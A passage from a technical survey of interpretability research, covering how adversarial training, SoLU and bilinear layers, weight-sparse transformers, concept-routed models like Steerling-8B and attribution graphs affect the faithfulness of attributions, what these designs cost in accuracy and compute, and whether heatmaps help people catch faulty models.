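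They also distinguish the data manifold from a signal manifold, which includes only the parts of the image that carry information about the class. An ideal classifier's gradients would lie along the signal manifold. In one experiment, they added an irrelevant letter "A" to handwritten digits. Noise on the letter affected a standard network less than noise on the digit did, and adversarial training made this difference much larger. Their theory predicts no such separation when backgrounds are correlated with the class, as they often are in datasets with many classes.

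On CIFAR-10, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with three kinds of robust training at many strengths. As the strength increased, the networks first became less sensitive to changes off the surface, with little loss of accuracy. Beyond a certain point, they also became less sensitive to realistic changes, and accuracy fell steeply. The gradients looked most natural at intermediate strength, judged by their similarity to gradients from a generative model.

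This measure compares the gradient with the data, not with the network's behaviour. In the retraining tests by Kim and colleagues and by Shah and colleagues, scores generally kept rising with attack strength. The studies may have covered different ranges of strength, but the attack strength that gives the most natural-looking gradients need not give the most faithful ones.

The connection between how gradients look and how robust a classifier is holds in both directions. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained classifiers directly to have gradients that match human perception, and the classifiers became considerably more resistant to attacks.

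### Sparser attributions at a high cost in accuracy

Bhusal and colleagues compared standard and adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, which contains ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. They also tested adversarially trained networks with an extra block that smooths the feature maps. For feature maps A, the block computes

A + Conv(G(A))

where G blurs each map with a small Gaussian filter and Conv is a learned 1×1 convolution that mixes the blurred maps. The blur removes abrupt local changes that could make the gradient jump, while the first term keeps the original detail. They placed the block near the start of the network.

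| Dataset | Accuracy, standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, under attack | 9.5% | 67.7% | 66.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10, under attack | 4.8% | 54.3% | 53.9% |
| ImageNette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| ImageNette, under attack | 1.6% | 12.2% | 13.5% |

Adversarial training doubled the error rate on CIFAR-10 and raised it almost eightfold on ImageNette, where the network still misclassified most images under attack. These drops in accuracy are much larger than those from converting a network to B-cos layers.

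They measured attributions on 1,000 images per dataset that all three networks classified correctly. Sparsity is the Gini index, which is 0 if all pixels have equal scores and close to 1 if a single pixel has nearly all of the total score. Output-side instability is the largest ratio of the relative change in the attribution to the change in the logits, over small changes to the image that don't alter the prediction. Faithfulness is the average fall in the output as ROAD fills in the highest-scoring pixels.

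| Measure | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fashion-MNIST** | | | |
| Sparsity, gradient | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Output-side instability, gradient | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Faithfulness, gradient | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Faithfulness, Integrated Gradients | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| **CIFAR-10** | | | |
| Sparsity, gradient | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Output-side instability, gradient | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
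| Faithfulness, gradient | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Faithfulness, Integrated Gradients | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| **ImageNette** | | | |
| Sparsity, gradient | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Output-side instability, gradient | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| Faithfulness, gradient | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Faithfulness, Integrated Gradients | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Adversarial training improved the ROAD faithfulness scores of Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette but not on Fashion-MNIST. The improvements are weak evidence that the attributions became more faithful, because ROAD scores aren't strictly comparable across networks. IDSDS would be a fairer test.

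Sparsity isn't evidence of faithfulness either. A network that relies on many pixels should have a spread-out attribution.

When Bhusal and colleagues added random noise to the images, the heatmaps of adversarially trained networks changed less than those of standard networks, and smoothing made them even more stable. The worse output-side result is compatible with this, because that measure divides the change in attribution by the change in the logits. For example, if a standard network's attribution changes by 20% while its logits change by 2, the ratio is 0.1. If an adversarially trained network's attribution changes by 10% while its logits change by 0.5, the ratio is 0.2. Adversarial training is meant to keep the output steady, so it tends to raise this ratio even if the attributions become more stable.

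Smoothing recovered much of the lost output-side stability on Fashion-MNIST and ImageNette but almost none on CIFAR-10, where placing the smoothing block later in the network gave slightly worse results than leaving it out. Replacing the Gaussian filter with a mean or median filter made the ImageNette attributions more stable than the standard network's by this measure, but on Fashion-MNIST both filters made Integrated Gradients less stable. The main comparison doesn't include a network that combines smoothing with ordinary training, so it can't show whether that combination would give some of the benefit with less loss of accuracy.

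Sixty-five graduate students with experience in computer vision each rated gradient heatmaps from all three kinds of network for 20 images, on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which kind of network had produced which heatmap.

| Rating | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation is sufficient | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| I trust the classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

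When participants saw the three heatmaps side by side, they chose the smoothed network's as the easiest to understand in 58% of cases, the adversarially trained network's in 27% and the standard network's in 15%. The study measures plausibility. Participants trusted the most accurate network's classifications least, which is a risk if people use heatmaps to decide which model to rely on.

### Text classifiers and transformers

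Attacks on text replace words or characters, because text has no direct equivalent of a tiny change to a pixel. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, trained 32 versions of BERT and RoBERTa on equal numbers of original and attacked texts, using four datasets and four kinds of attack. To measure fidelity, they masked tokens in order of their Integrated Gradients scores until the prediction changed. If this took 30% of the tokens, fidelity was 70%. The table gives average fidelity on unaltered texts, with the range over the four attacks used in training.

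| Dataset | BERT, before | BERT, after | RoBERTa, before | RoBERTa, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 49.1 | 45.4–49.9 | 45.5 | 42.0–49.2 |
| Posts about climate change | 67.8 | 65.8–69.4 | 72.2 | 68.8–72.4 |
| Toxic comments on Wikipedia | 30.4 | 41.2–64.3 | 11.8 | 28.0–61.3 |
| Toxic comments on news sites | 10.3 | 32.1–80.5 | 5.0 | 60.3–86.9 |

Fidelity barely changed on two datasets and rose sharply on the two about toxic comments. But the increases may not mean better attributions. About 91% of the Wikipedia comments are harmless, and masking words in a harmless comment shouldn't make it toxic. The original RoBERTa kept its prediction for 86% of these comments however many tokens were masked. This sensible behaviour lowers the fidelity score. Training on attacked comments may simply have made the models more likely to classify damaged text as toxic.

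Crothers and colleagues conclude that adversarial training has no consistent effect on fidelity in text classifiers, contrary to an earlier, smaller study by Yoo and Qi (2021). They advise against ever using masking scores to compare models. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns that in domains other than images, robust features often don't match patterns people recognise, and that adversarial training can make explanations less faithful.

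Most of the positive evidence comes from small convolutional networks, and Bhusal and colleagues name transformers and larger models as the next step. For vision transformers, penalizing unstable attributions may improve stability with less loss of accuracy than adversarial training. In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026), such a penalty raised a stability score for ViT-B/16 from 0.14 to 0.27 and lowered accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes by only 0.28 points. However, the score measures stability under changes such as flipping the image, not under adversarial attacks.

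### Easier to explain, or different features?

Adversarial training can improve an attribution by changing which features the network uses. Tsipras and colleagues show this with a simple classification problem. One feature matches the class (+1 or −1) 95% of the time. Each of the many other features is almost pure noise, but its average is slightly positive for class +1 and slightly negative for class −1.

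A classifier that averages 10,000 weak features is right 99.9% of the time if each feature leans toward the correct class by 0.03 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 toward the wrong class reverses the lean and reduces accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature stays at 95% under the same attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for data of this kind, any classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack, even with unlimited training data.

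The robust classifier gets an attribution with a single important feature, while the accurate one gets 10,000 tiny scores. Both attributions are faithful. The robust classifier is easier to explain because it ignores most of the evidence, which also makes it less accurate.

Something similar seems to happen in image networks. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) reports that an adversarially trained network outperformed a standard one on images with altered textures, which suggests that it relies more on shape. Its heatmaps may therefore follow an object's outline because the network has learned to use the outline. BlockMNIST provides the best evidence that adversarial training can also make the same decision easier to explain, because the standard and adversarially trained networks both relied on the digit and were equally accurate. Nobody has shown this as clearly for natural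 photographs.

A developer therefore can't explain a standard network by training a robust copy and showing the copy's heatmaps, because the two networks may agree on most images but rely on different features. To benefit from the clearer attributions, the developer has to deploy the robust network and accept its lower accuracy.

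## Language models designed so that their computation can be traced

Researchers have tested most of the designs described so far on classifiers, which give one set of logits per input. A generative language model gives a new set of logits for every token it writes, and each written token becomes part of the input for the next. Attributing every token of a 300-token answer to all the tokens before it, including a 200-token prompt, produces 104,850 scores. Late in the answer, much of the attribution may fall on tokens the model wrote earlier, which also need explaining.

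People who study these models therefore often ask which internal features, as well as which input tokens, caused an output. An internal feature is a neuron, or a direction in the network's activations, that responds to some property of the text, such as mentions of France.

An internal feature is readable if a person can tell what it responds to, but an attribution to a readable feature isn't necessarily faithful. For example, a neuron that fires at every mention of France is readable even if no later layer uses it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* raises this problem for probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a concept in a finished network's activations. A probe can accurately detect information that the network doesn't use. Developers tested several of the designs below mainly for readability.

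### Softmax linear units

Between its attention layers, a transformer has feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Their neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, suspected that networks represent more internal features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons, which they call superposition. At Anthropic, they tried to discourage this with a new activation function:

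SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The softmax in SoLU runs over all the neurons in a layer, so large values suppress small ones. For example, the vectors (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, −1, −1) have the same length. SoLU turns the first into (1.42, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0.44, 0.44, −0.06, −0.06), which is less than half as long as the first result. A feature therefore keeps more of its magnitude if it has a neuron to itself.

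Models with SoLU alone performed like standard models 30 to 50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm after the activation restored the lost performance. At sizes up to 50 billion parameters, the resulting models performed like standard models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size, and training was less than 1% slower.

To measure readability, evaluators spent one or two minutes per neuron looking at texts that activated it strongly, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They counted a neuron as readable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of readable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In the 50-billion-parameter model, the share rose only from 33% to 42%, and each of these percentages comes from just 60 neurons.

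The extra LayerNorm also weakens the case for SoLU, because it turns (0.44, 0.44, −0.06, −0.06) back into (1, 1, −1, −1), so features spread over several neurons can still pass through. Elhage and colleagues found signs of this in a neuron that responded to the words "left" and "right". After the LayerNorm, far more of the neuron's weak activations were unrelated to either word. The researchers later became more pessimistic about their readability test because it covers only strong activations.

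They did not test whether attributions became more faithful. They came closest in a one-layer model, where a neuron affects the logits only through its output weights, apart from the effect of normalization. One neuron fired on text in base64, a code that represents data as strings of letters and digits. Its output weights raised the logits of random-looking mixed-case strings and lowered those of common English words. In a deeper model, later layers also process a neuron's output, so its output weights don't give its whole effect.

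### Bilinear layers

A bilinear layer removes the activation function altogether. It multiplies two linear functions of its input, number by number:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

A bilinear layer is SwiGLU without the nonlinear function on one of the two factors. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) credits Sharkey (2023) with suggesting that such layers would be easier to interpret. Each output of a bilinear layer is a sum of products x_i·x_j with coefficients that are the same for all inputs, whereas the weights that matter in a ReLU layer depend on which units are on. A researcher can therefore study a bilinear layer's coefficients without running the model on any text.

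For one output, the coefficients form a symmetric matrix B, and the output is xᵀBx. An eigendecomposition rewrites this as a sum of squares:

xᵀBx = Σ_k λ_k · (e_k·x)²

Each eigenvector e_k is a pattern in the input, and the eigenvalue λ_k sets how strongly the pattern raises or lowers the output. The product x₁x₂, for example, has the eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalues of ½ and −½. At x = (3, 1), the first pattern contributes 4 and the second contributes −1, so the output is 3.

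Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, applied this method to toy tasks, image classifiers and language models. They found that a few eigenvectors often captured most of a layer's structure and that many of these were readable. They describe bilinear layers' performance as competitive and recommend the layers as a replacement for current activation functions.

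The decomposition attributes an output exactly to patterns, but it doesn't determine how to divide the credit between input features. For x₁x₂ at (3, 1), Input×Gradient gives (3, 3), which adds up to twice the output, while Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives (1.5, 1.5). The decomposition also covers only one layer at a time. Each additional bilinear layer doubles the degree of the polynomial, as in PolyGIN, and a language model also has attention and normalization between these layers.

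### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which almost all weights are zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with dense matrices and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about 1 in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron has only a few connections, so a researcher can follow them one by one.

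The models learned to write Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. A circuit is a set of nodes (neurons and other individual channels) and the nonzero weights between them. The search froze every node outside the circuit at its average activation. At the same performance, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar training loss.

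The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double quotes and negative for single quotes.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the quotation mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string.
3. The sign of the copied signal determines which closing mark the model predicts.

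Gao and colleagues found that freezing every node outside one of their circuits at its average left performance on the circuit's task nearly intact, while removing just the circuit severely damaged that performance. They concede that freezing nodes this way is an imperfect test. It can also create combinations of activations that never occur in normal use, the same problem that blank patches cause in images.

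A circuit for closing lists provided stronger evidence because it predicted the model's mistakes on new inputs. The model has to write "]" after a flat list and "]]" after a nested one. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages the detector's signal over all the tokens so far, and compares the average with a threshold. For example, the detector might output 1 at each opening bracket, and the threshold might be 0.15.

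| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | "]" |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | "]]" |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | "]" (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | "]]" (wrong) |

The full model made both kinds of mistake. The long-list attack also worked on dense models of similar ability, which suggests that those models count brackets in a similar way.

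Explaining each circuit took a researcher about a day, and Gao and colleagues chose three tasks that looked simple. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, most of which play no part in the explanation. Tracing these connections without already knowing the task would be difficult.

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and use as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues could not scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. Making a model larger without adding nonzero weights improved both performance and interpretability, but they don't expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

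*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests whether a person can explain what a single weight does. It examines a sparse coding model from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a small dense language model. A substantial share of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had an interpretable role, far more than in the dense models. The paper also counts zeros as trivially interpretable, which alone makes almost the whole model interpretable when 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero. The result for nonzero weights is therefore more informative. Knowing a weight's role in one setting doesn't fully explain it, because the same weight can contribute to several circuits.

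### Routing predictions through named concepts

The company Guide Labs built a much larger model, with 8 billion parameters, whose logits split into contributions from named concepts. The company's *Steerling-8B* (2026) presents it as the first interpretable model that can trace any token it generates to the input, to concepts people understand and to its training data. The tracing to training data is a search for similar training texts, which doesn't show that those texts influenced the output.

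*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes how the model works:

1. Before training, an automated system labels short pieces of the training text with concepts from a library of 33,732, such as "state elections" or a formal tone.
2. For each token it has to predict, the transformer computes a vector h. One small network estimates from h which named concepts are present. Another does the same for 101,196 unnamed concepts, whose meaning the model is free to choose.
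3. Every concept has its own learned vector. The model adds up the vectors of the active named concepts to get k, and those of the active unnamed ones to get u.
4. It computes the remainder, ε = h − k − u, and passes k + u + ε to the final layer.

The final layer is linear. With w_y as its weights for token y, the logit is

logit_y = k·w_y + u·w_y + ε·w_y

The first two terms split further into one contribution per concept. After the second stage of training, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active at once.

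The sum k + u + ε equals h exactly for any choice of k and u, because ε is whatever remains after subtracting them from h. The split is therefore informative only if the remainder is small and the concepts mean what their names suggest. Training encourages both. One part of the loss rewards correct concept predictions, another trains the unnamed concepts to capture what the named ones miss, and the model sometimes has to predict without the remainder.

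Guide Labs measured the share of the prediction that comes from concepts by adding the absolute contributions of named and unnamed concepts, then dividing by the total absolute contribution of named concepts, unnamed concepts and the remainder. The average share was 0.85 after the first stage of training, 0.88 after the second and 0.89 after instruction tuning. A high share can include a large contribution from unnamed concepts. If named concepts contribute 3 to a logit, unnamed concepts 5 and the remainder 1, the share is 8/9, or about 0.89, although named concepts provide only a third of the logit.

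Leaving out the remainder would raise the share to 1, but it lowered accuracy in an experiment with a model of about a billion parameters. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, fell from about 36% to 31%. Guessing gets 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance.

It is unclear how much the design reduces performance at 8 billion parameters. Before instruction tuning, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size averaged 57.8%. After instruction tuning, it averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 45.4% for five other models. The other models used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation and had different training data.

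Guide Labs also made a fairer comparison by training smaller models with and without the concept module, and found no sign that the module hurts performance more as models grow. Loss fell faster with added computation when the module was present, partly because the module handicaps the smallest models, where it makes up about 89% of the parameters. Its share falls to about 4% at 8 billion parameters. Guide Labs did not train a standard model of that size on the same data, so the module's effect on performance there is an extrapolation.

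Guide Labs tested whether concepts affect the output by adding a concept's vector to the activations and letting the model continue a text. Another language model rated how strongly the concept appeared and how good the text was, each from 0 to 2. The table gives averages over 72 concepts.

| Method | Concept present | Text quality |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Naming the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
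| Adding the vector, after the first stage of training | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Adding the vector, after the second stage | 1.25 | 1.06 |

After the first stage, Guide Labs could not activate about a third of the concepts, no matter how strongly it added their vectors. The second stage included training on such interventions. The results show that the vectors can control the text, with some loss of quality. They don't show that a concept's score correctly predicts how much a logit would change, although the paper's definition of faithfulness requires this.

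A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises the worry that training a model to look interpretable could produce concept labels with no causal role in its decisions. The concepts do affect the last step, because their vectors contribute to the logits. But the layers before the module may already have determined the next word, in which case the concepts only describe that earlier choice. A concept can also encode more than its name suggests, as in the paper's example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Its score would correctly predict the effect of changing the concept, but its name would mislead the reader.

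Steerling-8B uses Integrated Gradients to attribute its output to input tokens, with a mask token as the baseline. The model is trained to fill in masked tokens, so the baseline is a kind of input it was trained on, unlike a blank patch given to an ordinary image classifier. The points between the mask and the real token are mixtures of the two token vectors and never occur in training, although the paper describes the whole path as familiar to the model. None of the paper's four interpretability measures tests the attributions to input tokens.

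### Attribution graphs

Researchers can build a substitute model whose decisions are easier to attribute, instead of changing the original. This approach grew out of work on sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a network's activations from a large set of learned features, only a few of which are active at once. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used a sparse autoencoder to extract readable features from a trained one-layer transformer.

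In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic replaced a model's feed-forward layers with a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it uses features that are rarely active, but it learns to reproduce those layers' outputs from their inputs. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of later layers.

The summary *Paper of the Day* explains that, for a given prompt, the method holds the attention weights and normalization divisors fixed at their values in the original model. Several attribution methods for input tokens make the same simplification. Each feature is then connected to the next by a chain of multiplications by constants. Suppose a feature has an activation of 3 and writes 2 units per unit of activation. If the attention weight is 0.5 and the divisor is 4, its direct effect on a later feature that reads the result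 with a weight of 1 is 3 × 2 × 0.5 / 4 = 0.75. An attribution graph shows these effects as arrows from the input tokens through the features to the logits.

The substitute misses much of what the original model does. When it runs on its own, even the largest transcoder predicts the same most likely next token as the original model on only half of the test prompts, according to the summary in Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*. This agreement rate can differ from the share of the computation that the transcoder captures, since two models can agree on a token for different reasons or differ only slightly when they disagree.

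The graphs include error nodes, which hold the difference between the original layer's output and the transcoder's. If a layer contributes 10 to a logit and the features account for 8, the error node contributes the other 2. This makes the total correct, but nobody knows what the 2 represents. Error nodes have arrows leading out but none leading in, so a researcher who traces an output back to one cannot trace it any further.

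Fixing the attention weights hides another part of the computation. In the example above, suppose the token also carries 10 units from other sources. The later feature then receives (6 + 10) × 0.5 / 4 = 2. According to the graph, removing the first feature would lower this by 0.75. But if the removal also reduces the attention weight to 0.2, the later feature receives 10 × 0.2 / 4 = 0.5, so the actual drop is 1.5. Fixed divisors can also cause large errors, as Baroni and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small.

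*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) adds the missing account of attention. Before the softmax, an attention score depends on the product of a query and a key. If each is a sum over features, the product is a sum over pairs of features, much as in a bilinear layer. The method can then attribute the score to pairs such as a question feature at one token and a name feature at another. Gao and colleagues regard this as progress, but note that the results are rarely simple because the computation is spread across many attention heads.

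Because of these approximations, researchers treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it on the original model. The open-source library described in PyPI's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability* lets them set a feature to any value and see how the output changes. If a graph shows that the answer "Paris" depends on a feature for France, turning that feature off should make "Paris" less likely. A successful test confirms that the feature matters, but the graph may still have left out other causes.

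Such a test is still necessary when features are readable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites recent findings that sparse autoencoders trained with different random seeds produce different features, and that random autoencoders did as well as trained ones on some tests, including editing a model's behaviour. These findings concern autoencoders rather than transcoders, but they show that an intervention needs a comparison with random features to be convincing.

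Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps. According to Neuronpedia, researchers from EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have since joined Anthropic in replicating and extending the method.

### Comparing the two routes

The table compares the three approaches whose developers tested internal features by intervention.

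| Approach | What is exact | What is approximate or missing | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformer | The circuit consists of the model's own weights | The circuit covers one task, with everything else frozen at its average | Tens of millions of nonzero weights |
| Concept-routed model | The split of each logit into concepts and a remainder | How earlier layers activate the concepts, and what the unnamed ones mean | 8 billion parameters |
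| Attribution graph | The sum of direct effects for one prompt, including error nodes | Changes in attention and divisors, and the causes of errors | Anthropic's production models |

Weight-sparse models provide the best evidence that an explanation matches the computation, because the explanation correctly predicted new mistakes, but they are by far the smallest models. Steerling-8B is much larger and exposes its last step exactly, but that step is a small part of the computation. Attribution graphs trace earlier steps and work on existing models, but each graph covers a single prompt. Gao and colleagues add that circuits built from a substitute model may partly reflect the substitute instead of the original. Nobody has compared the three approaches with the same faithfulness test.

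Gao and colleagues combined the two routes by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps called bridges that translate activations between them at every layer. A researcher can then find a readable feature in the sparse model, change it, and carry the change over to the dense model. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark made a four-layer dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar change to the signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

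These results are preliminary, and building a sparse model that copies everything a leading model does would take far too much computation. Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models only on narrow but important kinds of behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests.

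## What attribution-friendly design would cost developers and give overseers

Hesse and colleagues made the most systematic measurement of how the faithfulness of attributions relates to accuracy. For each ImageNet network in their benchmark, they plotted the highest IDSDS that any attribution method reached against top-1 accuracy. More accurate networks tended to score lower, and they present this as the first large-scale confirmation of a trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

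The benchmark covers only eleven networks, nine of which are ResNets or modified ResNets. Even if these networks were unrelated, a rank correlation would need a magnitude of about 0.62 to be significant at the 5% level, and Hesse and colleagues report no coefficient. Accuracy also can't fully explain the scores. After fine-tuning, ResNet-18 is only 2.2 points more accurate than BagNet-33, but BagNet-33 has by far the highest score, partly because the test suits networks that add up evidence from separate image patches.

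The plot therefore suggests that, among common image classifiers, the usual ways of gaining accuracy lowered this measure of attribution quality. Adding depth lowered it more than adding width did for a similar gain in accuracy. These results can't be used to predict what would happen to a language model.

### Ranking the choices by cost

The table orders the main design choices roughly from cheapest to most expensive, using the measurements from earlier sections.

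| Choice | Measured cost | What improved |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining logits instead of probabilities | None | IDSDS of almost all methods |
| Folding batch normalization | None | Usually localisation with LRP |
| Binary cross-entropy for the final layer | Under 1 point of accuracy (ResNet-50) | Localisation |
| Converting a ResNet-50 to B-cos | 0.3 points, plus slower layers | Localisation |
| Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 XL | 1% higher loss on web text | Direct effects on logits become exact |
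| Removing biases from a ResNet-50 without batch normalization | 2.3 points | IDSDS of almost all methods |
| BagNet-33 instead of ResNet-50 | 8.6 points, and over three times slower | IDSDS |
| Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 | 10.4 points, and many times the training compute | Retraining tests of gradients |
| Weight-sparse language model | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | Size of the circuit for a task |

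The first two choices leave the network unchanged and affect only how someone reads it. A new final layer changes the network only slightly. All three can remove distortions from an attribution, but they can't simplify a complicated function. BagNet and adversarial training do simplify the function, but they reduce accuracy because the network doesn't use some of the evidence.

The choices in the middle are the hardest to judge. Their drawbacks are small enough for a developer to consider them, but most of the measurements come from image classifiers with well under a billion parameters. Researchers have also measured few combinations, so a developer can't estimate the combined effect of several choices by adding up their rows. Whether to remove bias terms from language models is largely settled, since many developers have already dropped them for other reasons.

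### Turning a loss penalty into compute

A language model developer will want to know how much extra compute a design needs to reach the same loss. Suppose, for illustration, that the reducible loss, the part that more training can remove, is proportional to compute to the power −0.05. If a design raises this loss by a fraction p, the developer needs (1 + p)^(1/0.05) = (1 + p)^20 times as much compute to bring it back down. A 1% increase then requires 1.22 times the compute, and a 5% increase 2.65 times.

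The result depends heavily on the exponent. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found an exponent of about 0.05 for the total loss, which its formula treats as entirely reducible. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) fitted a loss floor of 1.69 that no amount of compute removes. Its exponents of 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data combine into a compute exponent of 0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.154.

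| Rise in reducible loss | Compute needed, exponent 0.05 | Compute needed, exponent 0.154 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.22 times | 1.07 times |
| 5% | 2.65 times | 1.37 times |

The last column is less reassuring than it looks because papers usually report the total loss. If the total is 2.0 and the floor is 1.69, only 0.31 is reducible. A 1% rise in the total adds 0.02, which is 6.5% of the reducible part, and offsetting it takes about 1.5 times the compute. The closer a model gets to the floor, the more compute it takes to offset a given rise in total loss.

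GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had a 1% higher total loss on web text than its counterpart, which corresponds to 1.22 times the compute under the first law. A design that needs 1.22 times as much training and has slower layers that make it take 60% longer to run, as the first B-cos networks did at worst, would need 1.95 times the machine time. Nobody can do this calculation for Steerling-8B yet, because it has no matching standard model.

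### Do attributions help people find faulty models?

The benefit to overseers depends on whether attributions reveal problems they would otherwise miss. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and heatmaps, then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

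With plain gradients or SmoothGrad, testers gave a sound model a median rating of 4 and a model that relied on the background a median rating of 2. With Integrated Gradients, both models got a 3. Most testers noticed that the heatmaps for the model that relied on the background did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some recommended it anyway. They rejected models with other faults, such as wrong labels in the training data, much more firmly, mainly because they could see that the predictions were wrong.

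A follow-up study by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, recruited 200 participants and warned only one group about possible shortcuts, so the rest didn't know what to look for. It tested SmoothGrad, scores for human-defined concepts, and a method that shows influential training images. The table gives the median ratings on the same scale.

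| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led unwarned participants to reject the faulty model. SmoothGrad lowered the model's median rating by one point compared with predictions alone, but only to 3, the middle of the scale. That gives an overseer little basis for stopping a release.

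Gradient heatmaps also produced false alarms. On X-rays of hands with a hospital tag, Adebayo and colleagues compared these heatmaps with an ideal heatmap that marked only the tag. The similarity was 0.65 for a model that relied on the tag and 0.56 for a model that ignored it. Better attributions could help, because a faithful heatmap would leave an unused tag blank. The study tested only standard networks, so it doesn't show whether a different design would have prevented these false alarms.

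Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues object in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) that these similarity measures are hard to interpret. They found that heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the test for known shortcuts, while ideal heatmaps scored 1. They instead trained 100 models with a planted shortcut and 100 without, then trained a classifier to tell from a single heatmap which kind of model produced it. On unseen models, where guessing would be right half the time, the classifier was right 80% of the time when the shortcut was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for added noise.

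Heatmaps can therefore contain evidence that people don't see, and an overseer could use software to look for it. But the classifier learned from models with the same shortcut it later had to detect, while the participants didn't know about the shortcut in advance. The images were also simple artificial shapes.

A cue is even harder to find when it is missing from the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to associate a patch with one class and then misclassified an image without the patch. Grad-CAM couldn't mark the patch because it wasn't there. An attribution-friendly architecture would have the same limitation, since an attribution scores only the features of the input it explains. But the heatmaps as a whole may still differ. On images of the affected class without the shortcut, Cardozo and colleagues' classifier was right 84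 to 90% of the time.

### Do more faithful attributions help people more?

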